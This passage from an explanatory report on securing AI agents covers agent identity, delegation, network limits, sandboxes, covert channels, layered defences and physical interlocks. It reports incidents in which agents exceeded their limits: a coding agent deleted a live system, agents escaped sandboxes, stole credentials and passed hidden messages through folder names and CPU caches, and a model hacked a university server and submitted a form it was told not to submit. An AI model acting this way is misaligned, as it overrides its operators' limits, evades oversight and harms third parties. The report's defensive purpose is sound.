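NIST separately asked for advice on securing agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the filings and finds support for unique agent identities, narrow authorisation and revocation at machine speed, including from Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare. Some of these firms sell identity or security products, which makes their support weaker evidence, but the six security agencies recommend much the same.

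In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. On 27 October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, under these principles every agent has its own identity, which staff can trace to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. The agent also can't alter the record of its actions.

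NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. It plans to test them in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with working examples. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) A company that deploys an agent before the guide appears has to combine the available standards and technology itself.

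### Passing authority to other agents

An agent that starts a sub-agent needs some way to give it access. The easy way is to hand over its own token, but then the two look identical in the logs, and the sub-agent can do everything its parent can. Instead, the parent should ask the authorization server for a smaller token. If P is a set of permissions and E is the time at which they expire, the server should issue the new token only if

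P(child) ⊆ P(parent) and E(child) ≤ E(parent).

For example, the agent working on machine 114 might start a sub-agent to study the machine's error reports, with permission only to read the machine's health for ten minutes. That sub-agent could start another, but could pass on only that permission and the time remaining. No agent in the chain can exceed the first agent's 11 permissions. When the company cancels the first token, the server must also cancel every token that descends from it.

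The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would allow an agent to delegate without approval only if the grant has an explicit expiry time and the system records the chain of grants. According to NIST, Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, is meant to carry this information from one service to the next and ensure that authority shrinks as agents pass it on.

Authority also has to come with the request. Otherwise an agent with many rights becomes a confused deputy for people with few. The usual remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the requester have permission for it:

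P(allowed) = P(agent) ∩ P(requester).

Suppose a receptionist can file tickets but can't restart machines. If she asks the agent to restart one, the system refuses, even if the agent could restart it for a technician. An OAuth extension called token exchange supports this with a single token that identifies both the person who made the request and the agent acting for her.

Applied strictly, the rule would also block useful work. The receptionist has no right to replace drives, but if she reports a failed one, the company wants the agent to replace it. The company can solve this by giving staff and the monitoring software the narrower right to request a replacement. The request then starts a standard job with permissions the company set in advance.

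Combined information is a harder problem because a user may have the right to read each of ten documents but not the conclusions an agent can draw from all ten together. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of such a combined answer, and checking each document separately is not enough to do so.

### Amazon's Kiro agent and an AWS outage

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let its Kiro coding agent make changes to a service. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system, which caused a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times report described in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and AWS did not require a second person to review their changes. The Stack reports that a senior Amazon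 employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

In a published reply, Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It traces the problem to a misconfigured role and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. It also says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Financial Times had also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false".

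The two sides disagree more about blame than about access. Amazon accepts that a role was misconfigured, but its reply does not describe what Kiro did. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take. If that statement and the Financial Times report are both accurate, someone either approved the deletion or had turned off the request for approval, but no public account establishes which.

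The agent may have made a difference, even though Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same system. AWS's own security blog says that people pause or escalate when something seems unusual, whereas agents might not recognise ambiguities that are evident to humans. Engineers can be given broad roles partly because they hesitate when something seems wrong, and an agent that inherits such a role may not.

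A separate identity for Kiro, without permission to delete live systems, would probably have prevented the outage whichever version of events is correct. The engineer could have kept the broader role for their own work. Amazon instead reports adding "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for production access. Peer review adds a check on an engineer's access to live systems, but it may not stop an approved engineer from passing that access to an agent.

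### The people who can widen access

In the data centre, three groups of people could give the maintenance agent more access than its task needs. Administrators can change its permissions directly. Engineers can let it use their accounts, as the AWS case suggests, without changing its permissions. Managers can order an exception when a rule is delaying work for a customer. Training these people to be careful won't help much when a customer is pressing them for a fix in the middle of the night.

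For administrators, the main safeguard is dual control over every grant. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Someone requests a specific permission on a specific resource, with a reason and an end time.
2. A second person, who did not make the request and does not report to the requester, checks it against the ticket and the access matrix.
3. The identity system refuses to add the permission unless it has both approvals from two separate accounts.
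4. The system records both names, adds the permission and removes it at the end time.

The third step enforces the rule instead of relying on people to follow it. The rule also has to cover changes to itself, or one administrator could switch it off, make the grant and switch it back on. One person should be able to reduce access alone, because a mistaken reduction usually just delays a job.

Dual control is very effective against a single stolen administrator account, since the thief can't complete a grant alone. It is less effective against inattention. In the Anthropic study described earlier, testers failed to reject 86.4% of dangerous commands. If two people each missed bad grants at that rate, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 75% of them (0.864 × 0.864). If the second person trusts the first, the figure stays at 86.4%. People may do better with grants to an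 agent, which should be rarer than its everyday requests and come with more information, but two hasty approvals provide little protection.

NIST compares frequent approval requests to attacks that flood someone with login prompts until the user approves one. A company whose agent needs several grants a day should therefore fix its permission list before it adds approvers.

Preventing engineers from lending their accounts to agents requires a different safeguard, because lending an account involves no grant for a second person to review. The company can require a physical security key for every login to a privileged account and let agents run only on servers that hold no personal credentials. Engineers are also less likely to lend their accounts if getting the agent its own access takes five minutes instead of a week.

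Exceptions are safest when they expire automatically. If the agent needs to open the cage of machine 87 today, the exception should name that cage and expire tonight. Suppose managers allow one exception a week, each adding one permission. If none expires, the agent has 52 extra permissions after a year, or 1,248 permission-hours a day. If each lasts 24 hours, the average is about 3.4 permission-hours a day. If the agent keeps needing the same exception, the company should correct the permission list through the normal review.

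Some emergencies can't wait for a second person. The company could keep an emergency account that one administrator can use alone, provided that using it alerts several colleagues immediately, the access expires within an hour, and a review follows the next day. The agent should never be able to use this account or ask for it.

The agent still needs a way to request permissions it lacks. SpruceID, a digital identity company, proposes that each request should be understandable on its own, so that an approver can judge it later without the agent's help. Under this proposal, the approver could be a person or another authorised agent. Letting another agent approve requests seems unwise for privileged access. Two agents that can approve each other's requests can together change their own permissions, which the ban on agents changing their own permissions is meant to prevent.

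### Whether a right can leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no program can determine, for every possible set of access rules, whether an agent could ever gain access to, say, the power switches.

"Protection in Operating Systems" extends the access matrix with commands that change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present. It can then add or remove rights, and create or delete rows and columns. For example, a command might let X give Y the right to read a file if X owns it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it before. The question is whether, from a given starting matrix, a given right can ever leak.

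The proof shows that such a matrix can imitate any computer program. Rows stand for positions in the computer's memory, rights in the cells record what is stored there, and commands carry out the program's steps. Because commands can create new rows, the memory can grow without limit. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman arranged the commands so that the right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will reach such a state, so none can decide whether a right will leak.

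The result is easy to overstate. It rules out one procedure that works for every system, but people can still prove that a particular system is safe. It also says nothing about how likely a leak is. Its practical message is that a company should choose rules simple enough to check, and several restrictions make that possible:

| Restriction | Is there a general check? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Commands can't create new rows or columns | Yes, because the number of possible matrices is finite | The number can be enormous, and agents can't start sub-agents with their own identities |
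| Each command makes only one elementary change | Yes, as the 1976 paper proved | One command can't both create a sub-agent and give it a permission |
| Rights pass only by the fixed rules of the "take-grant" model | Yes, and it is fast | The company has to fit its own rules to the model |

Even a small matrix with 21 cells and ten possible rights in each has 2^210 possible states, or more than 10^63, so checking them one by one is impractical. For the take-grant model, *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) avoids this with a check whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system, even though the model allows new rows. Harrison and Ruzzo later showed that forbidding commands to remove rights does not by itself make the question decidable.

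The delegation rule gives the company an even simpler check. If agents can give permissions only to sub-agents they create, and only permissions they already have, then no agent in the chain can obtain a permission that the first agent lacked. To find out whether a sub-agent could gain access to the power switches during a drive replacement, the company only has to read the first agent's row.

That check covers only what the agents can do among themselves. If one administrator can add any permission alone, one mistake or one stolen account could give the agent access to the power switches, whatever its row contains now.

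## Limiting which machines and networks the agent can reach

The agent's 11 permissions determine what it can do on each system it contacts, but they work only if the software that checks them is sound. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents got administrator rights from a package service that should have refused them. The company should therefore also limit which machines the agent can contact, because a machine the agent can't contact is safe from it even if that machine's checks are faulty.

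Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have lowered the chance, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. In May 2025, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, but a year later such access was routine. Network limits cap the damage even if nobody can predict how the agent will fail.

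### What a node permission specifies

A node permission is a rule about one connection. It names the program that may connect, the node it may contact, the side that may open the connection, the protocol (the format the two sides use to communicate) and the operations allowed. To install an update on machine 114, the maintenance agent needs three:

| Node | Who opens the connection | Protocol | Operations |
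|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket service | The agent's software | HTTPS | Read the assigned ticket, add notes, close it |
| Package mirror | The agent's software | HTTPS | Download |
| Management interface of machine 114 | The agent's software | HTTPS | Read health, install, restart |

An ordinary firewall can enforce the first three columns because it can read the addresses and connection details on each message. It usually can't enforce the last column because HTTPS encrypts the request. For that, either the company needs a gateway that decrypts each request and forwards only the permitted kinds, or the node has to check the operation itself.

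It is easy to confuse who may open a connection with which way data can flow. If only the agent may open a connection to the mirror, the mirror can't contact the agent uninvited, but data can flow both ways once the connection is open. Only the limit to downloads keeps the agent from leaving files on the mirror.

People also forget protocols that run in the background, such as DNS. OpenAI's September incident went through DNS, and Diario TI reports that the company now limits both the names its agents can look up and the types of record they can request.

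Anthropic found several cases in October 2026 in which limits on operations would have helped, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form although it had been told to stop before that step. Another run sent the police a tip containing invented information, which ended up as spam. A gateway that let agents read web pages but not submit forms would probably have stopped both. It would not stop every leak, because an agent can put a message in the web address it requests.

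### Four levels of connection

An operator can choose between four broad levels of connection:

| Level | What the agent can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Work on files that someone put in its sandbox beforehand | The agent can't fetch a missing file, check current information or operate another machine |
| Stored copies only | Search saved web pages and install packages from an offline copy | Copies go out of date, and someone has to collect them |
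| Approved list | Use named live services, such as the ticket queue | Someone has to maintain the list, and work stalls if an entry is missing |
| Open internet | Use any public site | Almost no loss of usefulness, but the agent can harm strangers' systems and read instructions that strangers have planted |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands on the user's computer, and by default those commands have no network access. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that this prevents a command from uploading private files, which matters because the default settings let commands read most of the user's files. The restriction also prevents Codex from downloading the software libraries that many programs need, unless the user grants more access.

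Anthropic allowed live internet access in many internal evaluations and later restricted it. In one of the cases that led to the change, Claude Mythos Preview was using a scientific tool on a university's website when the tool returned an error. The model found a flaw in a script on the site and used it to run commands on the university's server. According to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, it did this to finish the calculation. Anthropic says these cases had minimal effects, but the university had no say in whether to take the risk.

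One agent can have different levels of network access for different needs. The maintenance agent needs an approved list for reaching the ticket service and the machines, and stored copies of packages and manuals. None of its jobs requires the open internet.

### Why an approved list is not enough

An approved list covers the agent's own connections but not those of the services on it. Suppose the ticket service sends notifications through an email gateway and can start routine jobs on an automation server, which also operates the power switches. The package mirror downloads from the internet. During an update job, the network looks like this, where an arrow means "can send requests to":

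```
agent --> management interface of machine 114
agent --> package mirror --> internet
agent --> ticket service --> email gateway --> internet
                         \-> automation server --> power switches
```

To find everything the agent might reach, start with the agent alone, add every node that an arrow leads to, and repeat from the new nodes until nothing changes:

1. The agent reaches the management interface, the package mirror and the ticket service.
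2. Through the mirror it reaches the internet, and through the ticket service it reaches the email gateway and the automation server.
3. Through the automation server it reaches the power switches.

The approved list has three entries, but the agent may be able to reach seven nodes. Suppose the company then removes the link from the mirror to the internet and fills the mirror by hand. The agent still reaches all seven, because the email gateway also leads to the internet. The company has to remove more links before the result changes:

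| Links removed | Nodes within reach | Internet? | Power switches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Yes, in two steps | Yes |
| Mirror to internet | 7 | Yes, in three steps | Yes |
| Mirror to internet, ticket service to email gateway | 5 | No | Yes |
| Both of those, and ticket service to automation server | 3 | No | No |

This calculation assumes the worst case, in which the agent can get every service to use its connections on the agent's behalf. Many services would not allow this. The mirror, for example, should contact only the sites that publish packages. But OpenAI's package service also had a narrow purpose, and flaws in it let agents use its internet connection for other things. GitLab, which makes a software development platform, warns that an agent that takes over a service on the list can use that service's connections. The company should therefore count a link unless someone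 can explain why nothing the agent sends could make the service misuse it.

Some network connections have to stay open, such as those OpenAI keeps for logging and measurement. 凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI gave an agent full control of a host machine in a copy of its environment, to find out whether the outer network limits would hold on their own. The firewall let the machine contact a measurement service. Through that connection, the agent reached a login function that the rules should have blocked and made the function contact an outside address.

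A company can often narrow a link that it can't remove. If the email gateway delivers the ticket service's messages only to staff addresses, technicians still get their notifications, and that path to the internet closes. If the automation server requires a technician's own approval before it cuts power, a ticket alone can't trigger the switches.

An agent can also affect programs outside its sandbox through the files it writes. OpenAI warns in its description of the Codex sandbox that an agent could alter a locally installed tool that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox. The network graph doesn't show this link, so the company deploying the agent also needs to know which programs outside the sandbox will run the agent's files or follow instructions in them.

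### Separate virtual machines

Agents often run programs as well as send commands to other systems. For example, the maintenance agent might write a short script to analyse a machine's error reports. The company has to isolate that script from the rest of the server it runs on and from the agent's other runs.

In a July 2026 talk reported by The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj compared the main ways to run an agent's script on a server. They differ in how the script interacts with the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network. A script that runs directly on the server is fast, but a flaw in the kernel could give it control of the whole machine. A container hides other programs and files from the script and limits its use of the processor and memory, but it shares the server's kernel, so the same flaw could expose the server.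 Google's gVisor handles many of the script's requests before they reach the kernel, so an attacker may have to defeat gVisor and then the kernel.

Bhardwaj favoured microVMs, which are small virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and the processor's hardware helps separate it from the real server. An agent that takes over this kernel would still have to find another flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machine, to control the server.

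He said that microVMs make an escape much harder, not impossible. In later tests by OpenAI, agents told to attack the company's defences did find ways out of virtual machines, according to the company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). In July, the agents had escaped mainly through the package service, which a stronger virtual machine would not have prevented.

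The company should give the maintenance agent a new virtual machine for each ticket and delete it when the ticket closes, so that the agent can't use a script or password left behind by an earlier run. But the virtual machine doesn't limit what the agent's commands do to other machines. If the agent sends machine 31 a restart command with a valid token over a permitted connection, machine 31 restarts.

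The company also has to make sure that the sandbox is running. GitLab's sandbox for agents needs certain software and system rights. If they are missing, the job runs without protection and the log shows a warning that may go unread, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead, and they have little reason not to. GitLab adds that the setting can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own software images.

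### Segments and rules the agent cannot change

Segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks traffic between them except where a rule allows it. In an undivided network of 200 machines, each machine can contact the other 199, which gives 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible connections. Dividing the network into ten segments of 20 machines, with no traffic between segments, reduces this to 10 × 20 × 19 = 3,800. An agent that takes over one machine can then directly attack 19 others instead of 199.

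Customers' programs may need to communicate across segments, and every exception that allows this restores part of the risk. The management interfaces are easier to separate because they don't need to communicate with each other, so the company can block all traffic between them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that relied on stored approvals and ran on a poorly segmented network. After compromising one of the agent's components, the attacker moved on to neighbouring agents that handled billing and refunds. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and strictly limiting what one agent can hand to another.

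A firewall rule is useful only if the agent can't change it. An agent that gains full control of its virtual machine can delete any rule stored there. The rule therefore belongs on equipment outside the virtual machine, under an account that can't be used from any machine the agent can reach.

People who limit an agent's network access tend to overlook the accounts that can change the network. On 19 July, agents that had stolen credentials from OpenAI's systems used them to create new public entry points in the company's cloud network, which may have exposed some internal systems to traffic from the internet. OpenAI has since added controls to prevent workloads, or services they have compromised, from changing their own network boundaries or creating new paths.

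In the data centre, the firewall's control panel should be a node in the graph. If any path leads from the agent to it, the agent might be able to add links, and the calculation in the table above no longer holds. If no path does, the links stay fixed, and a program can repeat the check after every change to the network in time proportional to the number of nodes and links.

### Shared services as message channels

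Blocking paths to the outside does not keep two agents inside from communicating. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it can pass information only to its caller. He considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote and owns. The program might do its job perfectly and still leak the data to its owner, probably without the customer ever finding out.

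Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. A program can leave information in storage that someone else can read. It can hide information in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. Or it can use what he called a covert channel, something never intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how fast the computer runs.

Storage is the most important of these for agents. If two runs of the maintenance agent can write to the ticket service and read each other's tickets, either can leave messages for the other without exploiting any flaw. The same is true of any shared service that keeps what an agent sends it. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service, its agents wrote messages in folder names. Lampson showed that even read-only access to a file can be enough if other programs can tell when the file is in use.

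Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He considered this impractical, and it would leave the maintenance agent unable to restart anything. His more useful second rule lets a confined program call another program, but that program must be confined in the same way unless the customer trusts it.

To trust a second program, the customer must believe that it will neither leak data nor help a confined program leak it. A large package service with many functions and an internet connection is unlikely to meet that standard. Lampson's rule therefore requires the company to confine the mirror along with the agent, with no internet connection and no storage shared between separate runs. The rule already covered the indirect path, through another program, that OpenAI's agents used 53 years later.

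The company could give each run its own read-only copy of the packages. Ticket notes are harder to restrict because the agent has to write something. A free-text note of 2,000 characters can hold about 16,000 bits. If the agent instead chooses from a menu of 16 outcomes, such as "drive replaced" or "cage locked", each note holds log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Six jobs a day would then give it 24 bits, too few to pass on a password quickly. For faults that fit none of the outcomes, the agent can still write a free-text note that only people can read.

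Covert channels are much harder to close. In OpenAI's tests, agents in separate virtual machines communicated through the cache, a small, fast memory in the processor that both machines shared. One agent changed what the cache held and the other measured how long data took to load, Engadget reports. According to ynet, researchers had pointed the agents towards possible channels or given them a method in most of these tests. The tests show that the channel exists but provide little evidence of whether an agent would find it during ordinary work.

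Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every covert channel in even a moderately complex system. He suggested limiting how much information a channel can carry if closing it would take too many resources. For a company that replaces drives, shared storage is a much higher priority than processor caches. If two agents must never communicate, the company can run them on separate physical servers, though this leaves some of the hardware idle.

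### Layers that fail together

Any one barrier may have a flaw, so the usual advice is to use several. This helps more if the barriers fail for different reasons.

Suppose three layers surround the maintenance agent: its virtual machine, a firewall on the server and another at the edge of the segment. Suppose also that each fails in 5% of attempts to get past it. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

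0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or once in 8,000 attempts. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause that disables all three at once. This might be a mistake in a configuration file that they share. The common cause then occurs in 0.5% of attempts, and each layer fails separately in about 4.5%. The probability that all three fail is roughly

0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.0051,

or about once in 200 attempts, 40 times as often as before.

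Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so more layers of the same kind barely help. A fourth layer that takes its rules from the same file would still leave the risk at about one in 200. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would reduce the risk to about one in 380 without adding a layer.

When several layers of access control fail together, the shared cause is often administrative. One person may have written all the rules under the same wrong assumption, or one stolen account may be able to change every layer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "multiple, overlapping" layers, but overlapping layers can still share a weakness. OpenAI's plan to control network access separately at the sandbox and across the wider cluster comes closer to making the layers independent, provided that different accounts control the two.

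The rates here are illustrative. Nobody has measured a 5% failure rate for such layers, and it is unclear what would count as one attempt. The more serious problem is that the calculation treats failures as random, like drive failures. An agent that deliberately searches for flaws can keep using one that works until somebody repairs it.

The agent may also be able to defeat the layers one at a time. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, it would need 20 attempts on average to get past one layer. If it keeps its position after each success, it would need about 60 attempts to get past all three, compared with 8,000 if it had to defeat them all in a single attempt. OpenAI's technical report claims that agents facing several independent controls must get around all of them "simultaneously", but that is true only if partial progress doesn't last. OpenAI's agents stored stolen keys and shared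 what they found, so an agent could begin where another had stopped.

The company should therefore ensure that any progress the agent makes through the layers of protection is temporary. Deleting the virtual machine after each ticket removes any foothold the agent has gained there, and replacing credentials makes stolen ones useless. Stopping the run when the innermost layer fails gives the agent less time to get through the next one.

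### Supplying what the task needs in advance

People who build agents object that isolation makes agents useless, or that it spoils tests by removing the conditions in which the agents will later work. OpenAI says stricter security has brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that physically disconnecting data centres from the internet would be worth the expense, partly because research teams would have to move to the sites.

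Careless isolation can also make an agent's behaviour worse, because an operator who cuts a connection without replacing what it provided is creating impossible tasks. Most of what an agent needs can come from somewhere else:

| Need | Substitute for a live connection |
|---|---|
| Software packages | A person or a separate program fetches them and puts them in a read-only location |
| Reference material | Saved and indexed web pages |
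| Websites to practise on or take tests with | Working copies on the operator's own servers |
| Something nobody foresaw | A request to a person |

Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI proposed the read-only location after the Hugging Face attack. He told The Stack that sandboxed agents did not need access to a caching proxy, a service that downloads packages on request and keeps copies, because other people or agents could put the packages in the read-only location for them. This is slower, but it leaves the agents no connected service to attack.

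Working copies of websites resolve much of the complaint about tests. WebArena, an independent research project, provides a shop, a forum, a content-management site and a software-development platform, all with realistic data and functions, that researchers can run on their own machines. It checks the agent's answers and also the results of its actions, such as whether the right code repository exists on the site after the agent is told to create one.

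The objection still holds for some tests. Anthropic moved some of its public evaluations offline but gave up others, and OpenAI claims only that "most evaluation" can work without the internet. Using saved pages also doesn't remove the risk of prompt injection, since a saved page keeps any instructions planted in it.

Isolation is much easier for the maintenance agent. The company knows what software its 200 machines run, so it can list the packages in advance. The main problem will be urgent security updates, because a mirror that staff fill once a week can leave the machines a week behind. 凤凰网 reports that some Finnish organisations suspended online services in October 2026 after two serious flaws were discovered in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and kept them suspended until they had installed the fixes. The company needs a procedure for getting such a fix onto the mirror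 within an hour, with one person to fetch it and another to check it. Without one, somebody is likely to reconnect the mirror to the internet for a night and forget to disconnect it.

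## Locks, machinery and other physical access

Some of the machines that the maintenance agent can contact open cages, cut power or move a robot arm. The company can rebuild a server after a bad command, but it can't undo an injury to a technician who was standing next to the robot. Physical access therefore needs its own rules, which depend on three questions:

1. What equipment can the agent operate?
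2. Who can physically reach the hardware that the agent runs on?
3. Which barriers can no software command remove?

The company's access matrix does not cover who can physically reach the agent's server. Visitors should be kept out, because they could plug in a device or walk off with a drive that has credentials on it. But staff need to reach the server to unplug it, and if the agent operates the lock on that room, a simple fault could keep them out. The company should put the server behind an ordinary mechanical lock, give the duty technician a key, and keep the room's door and power supply off the list of equipment the agent can operate.

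### Guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, doors and power switches. The main official guidance on using AI with it is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), with seven other agencies from Europe, North America and New Zealand. Its definition of operational technology includes building management, fire control and physical access control, so it covers the cage locks.

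The agencies sort equipment into layers, using a widely accepted scheme called the Purdue Model. The third column applies it to the data centre:

| Level | Contents | In the data centre | AI uses the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and devices that act on the physical world | Temperature sensors, lock bolts, robot motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Lock and robot controllers | Small predictive models that spot anomalies |
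| 2 | Supervision of one process | Control screen for the cooling | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Equipment records for the hall | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Ticket queue, email, the agent | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse exported data |

The maintenance agent doesn't fit this pattern because its language model runs at the business level but sends commands to locks and a robot at the lowest level, bypassing the levels where operators normally supervise equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC don't forbid this, but their worked example of oversight is a system that can only read data and recommend maintenance.

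For data, the agencies prefer designs in which the equipment network pushes information out and gives the AI system no lasting way in, because lasting access would make the AI system a permanent route for attackers. This works well for a model that predicts cooling failures, but an agent that unlocks cages has to send commands in. The company could adapt the idea without connecting the agent to the locks. The agent would leave requests in a queue outside the equipment network, and a small, fixed program inside would collect each request, check it against the open tickets and carry out only a few kinds, such as unlocking one cage.

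The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. The agent can therefore send a request to start the robot, but something other than the language model must check that the aisle is empty.

The agencies also want operators to limit how much AI controls equipment without human involvement, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. They suggest bringing in a person when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor casts doubt on it. For example, if the management interface shows that machine 114 is cool but a thermometer in its cage reads 60 °C, a technician should check the machine before the agent does anything else.

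If the AI system fails, the equipment should revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and the operator should decide in advance what level of performance triggers the change. Manual operation works only if staff still know how to do the job. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can lose their manual skills, and CISA, FBI and DOE (the US Department of Energy) separately advise testing manual controls regularly. In the data centre, technicians could replace drives by hand for one shift a month with the agent switched off.

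The guidance is voluntary. It acknowledges that current AI standards are mostly written for office and business computing, and that some equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A company buying new cage locks should check for such features and make sure it can turn them off.

### Interlocks

An interlock physically prevents a machine from taking an unsafe action, whatever command the machine receives. Suppose the robot works in an aisle that people enter through a gate, and opening the gate trips a switch that cuts power to the robot's motors. The switch has no network connection and doesn't depend on the robot's software. The arm won't move while the gate is open, even if the agent repeatedly sends "replace drive".

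A trapped-key interlock keeps the motors off even if a technician walks in and closes the gate behind them. The motors run only while a particular key is in their power switch, and the same key opens the gate. To go in, the technician has to switch the motors off and take the key, and they keep it in their pocket until the work is done.

Suppose the agent sends one unsafe command a year, such as starting the robot while someone is in the aisle, and the interlock fails on 0.5% of the occasions when it is needed. If every failure causes an accident, the expected rate is

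1 × 0.005 = 0.005 accidents a year,

or one in 200 years. This is an average, and the chance of at least one accident in the first ten years is about 5% (1 − 0.995¹⁰). A company with 20 such halls should expect an accident about once a decade.

The 0.5% depends on how often staff test the interlock, because a worn switch may give no sign of trouble until someone needs it. Suppose hidden faults occur at a rate of λ a year and staff test the switch every T years, repairing any fault they find. A fault then lasts for half the interval on average, so the chance that the switch is broken at a random moment is roughly λT/2. For a switch that breaks once a century, λ is 0.01, which gives:

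| Time between tests | Chance of failure when needed | Accidents, at one unsafe command a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.04% | One in 2,400 years |
| One year | 0.5% | One in 200 years |
| Five years | 2.5% | One in 40 years |

All of these figures assume that the agent can't alter the interlock. Suppose it can, and that it has turned the interlock off in 10% of the cases in which it sends an unsafe command. The rate is then

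0.1 + 0.9 × 0.005 ≈ 0.105 accidents a year,

or about one every ten years. If the agent always turns the interlock off first, there is one accident a year, as if the company had never installed it. A safety limit that exists only as a setting in the robot's ordinary software therefore doesn't justify the 200-year figure, however reliable that software is.

People can also defeat an interlock. A technician who has to adjust the robot while it moves may tape down the gate switch or keep a spare key in a drawer. The company can make this less tempting by providing a slow mode for adjustments, in which the robot moves only while the technician holds down a button.

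### Key switches and the Triton attack

Many safety devices are small computers that somebody has to be able to reprogram. In a refinery, for example, a safety instrumented system shuts down the process if conditions become dangerous. Its controllers often have a key switch that determines whether anyone can change their programs over the network.

In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a Saudi refinery, which E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh. They entered through a badly configured firewall, moved from the office network to the plant network, and installed malware now known as Triton on at least six controllers. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) describes two shutdowns. After the first, in June, engineers from Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, blamed a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted. The second,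 on 4 August, led investigators to the malware. The refinery was down for ten days and lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue, but suffered no physical damage.

The attack depended on the position of the controller's key switch. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, says the malware could deploy its payload only if the switch was set to "PROGRAM". E&E News reports that the attackers could overwrite only controllers left in that position. According to Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* (2021), the attack would have failed with the switch set to "Run". Dragos sells industrial security products, but its claim agrees with the government advisory.

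Idaho National Laboratory instead writes, in one passage, that the attackers put the key in "program" mode. This is hard to reconcile with the remote intrusion it describes, because someone has to be on site to turn a physical key. Staff had more likely left the keys in that position. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) similarly blame poor security practices at the refinery for allowing the reprogramming in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*.

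The controllers also raised alarms. According to Idaho National Laboratory, operators saw them but dismissed them because the plant's procedures required staff to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. Turning the keys back afterwards would not have stopped the malware, which, once installed, worked with the key in any position.

A damaged safety system doesn't cause an accident by itself because it doesn't run the process, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) explained, quoting ICS-CERT. An accident can happen if something else goes wrong, by chance or through an attacker's actions, while the protection is missing. At the refinery, the controllers detected an anomaly and shut the process down. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes that anomaly to bugs in the malware, so both good design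 and the attackers' mistakes helped protect the refinery.

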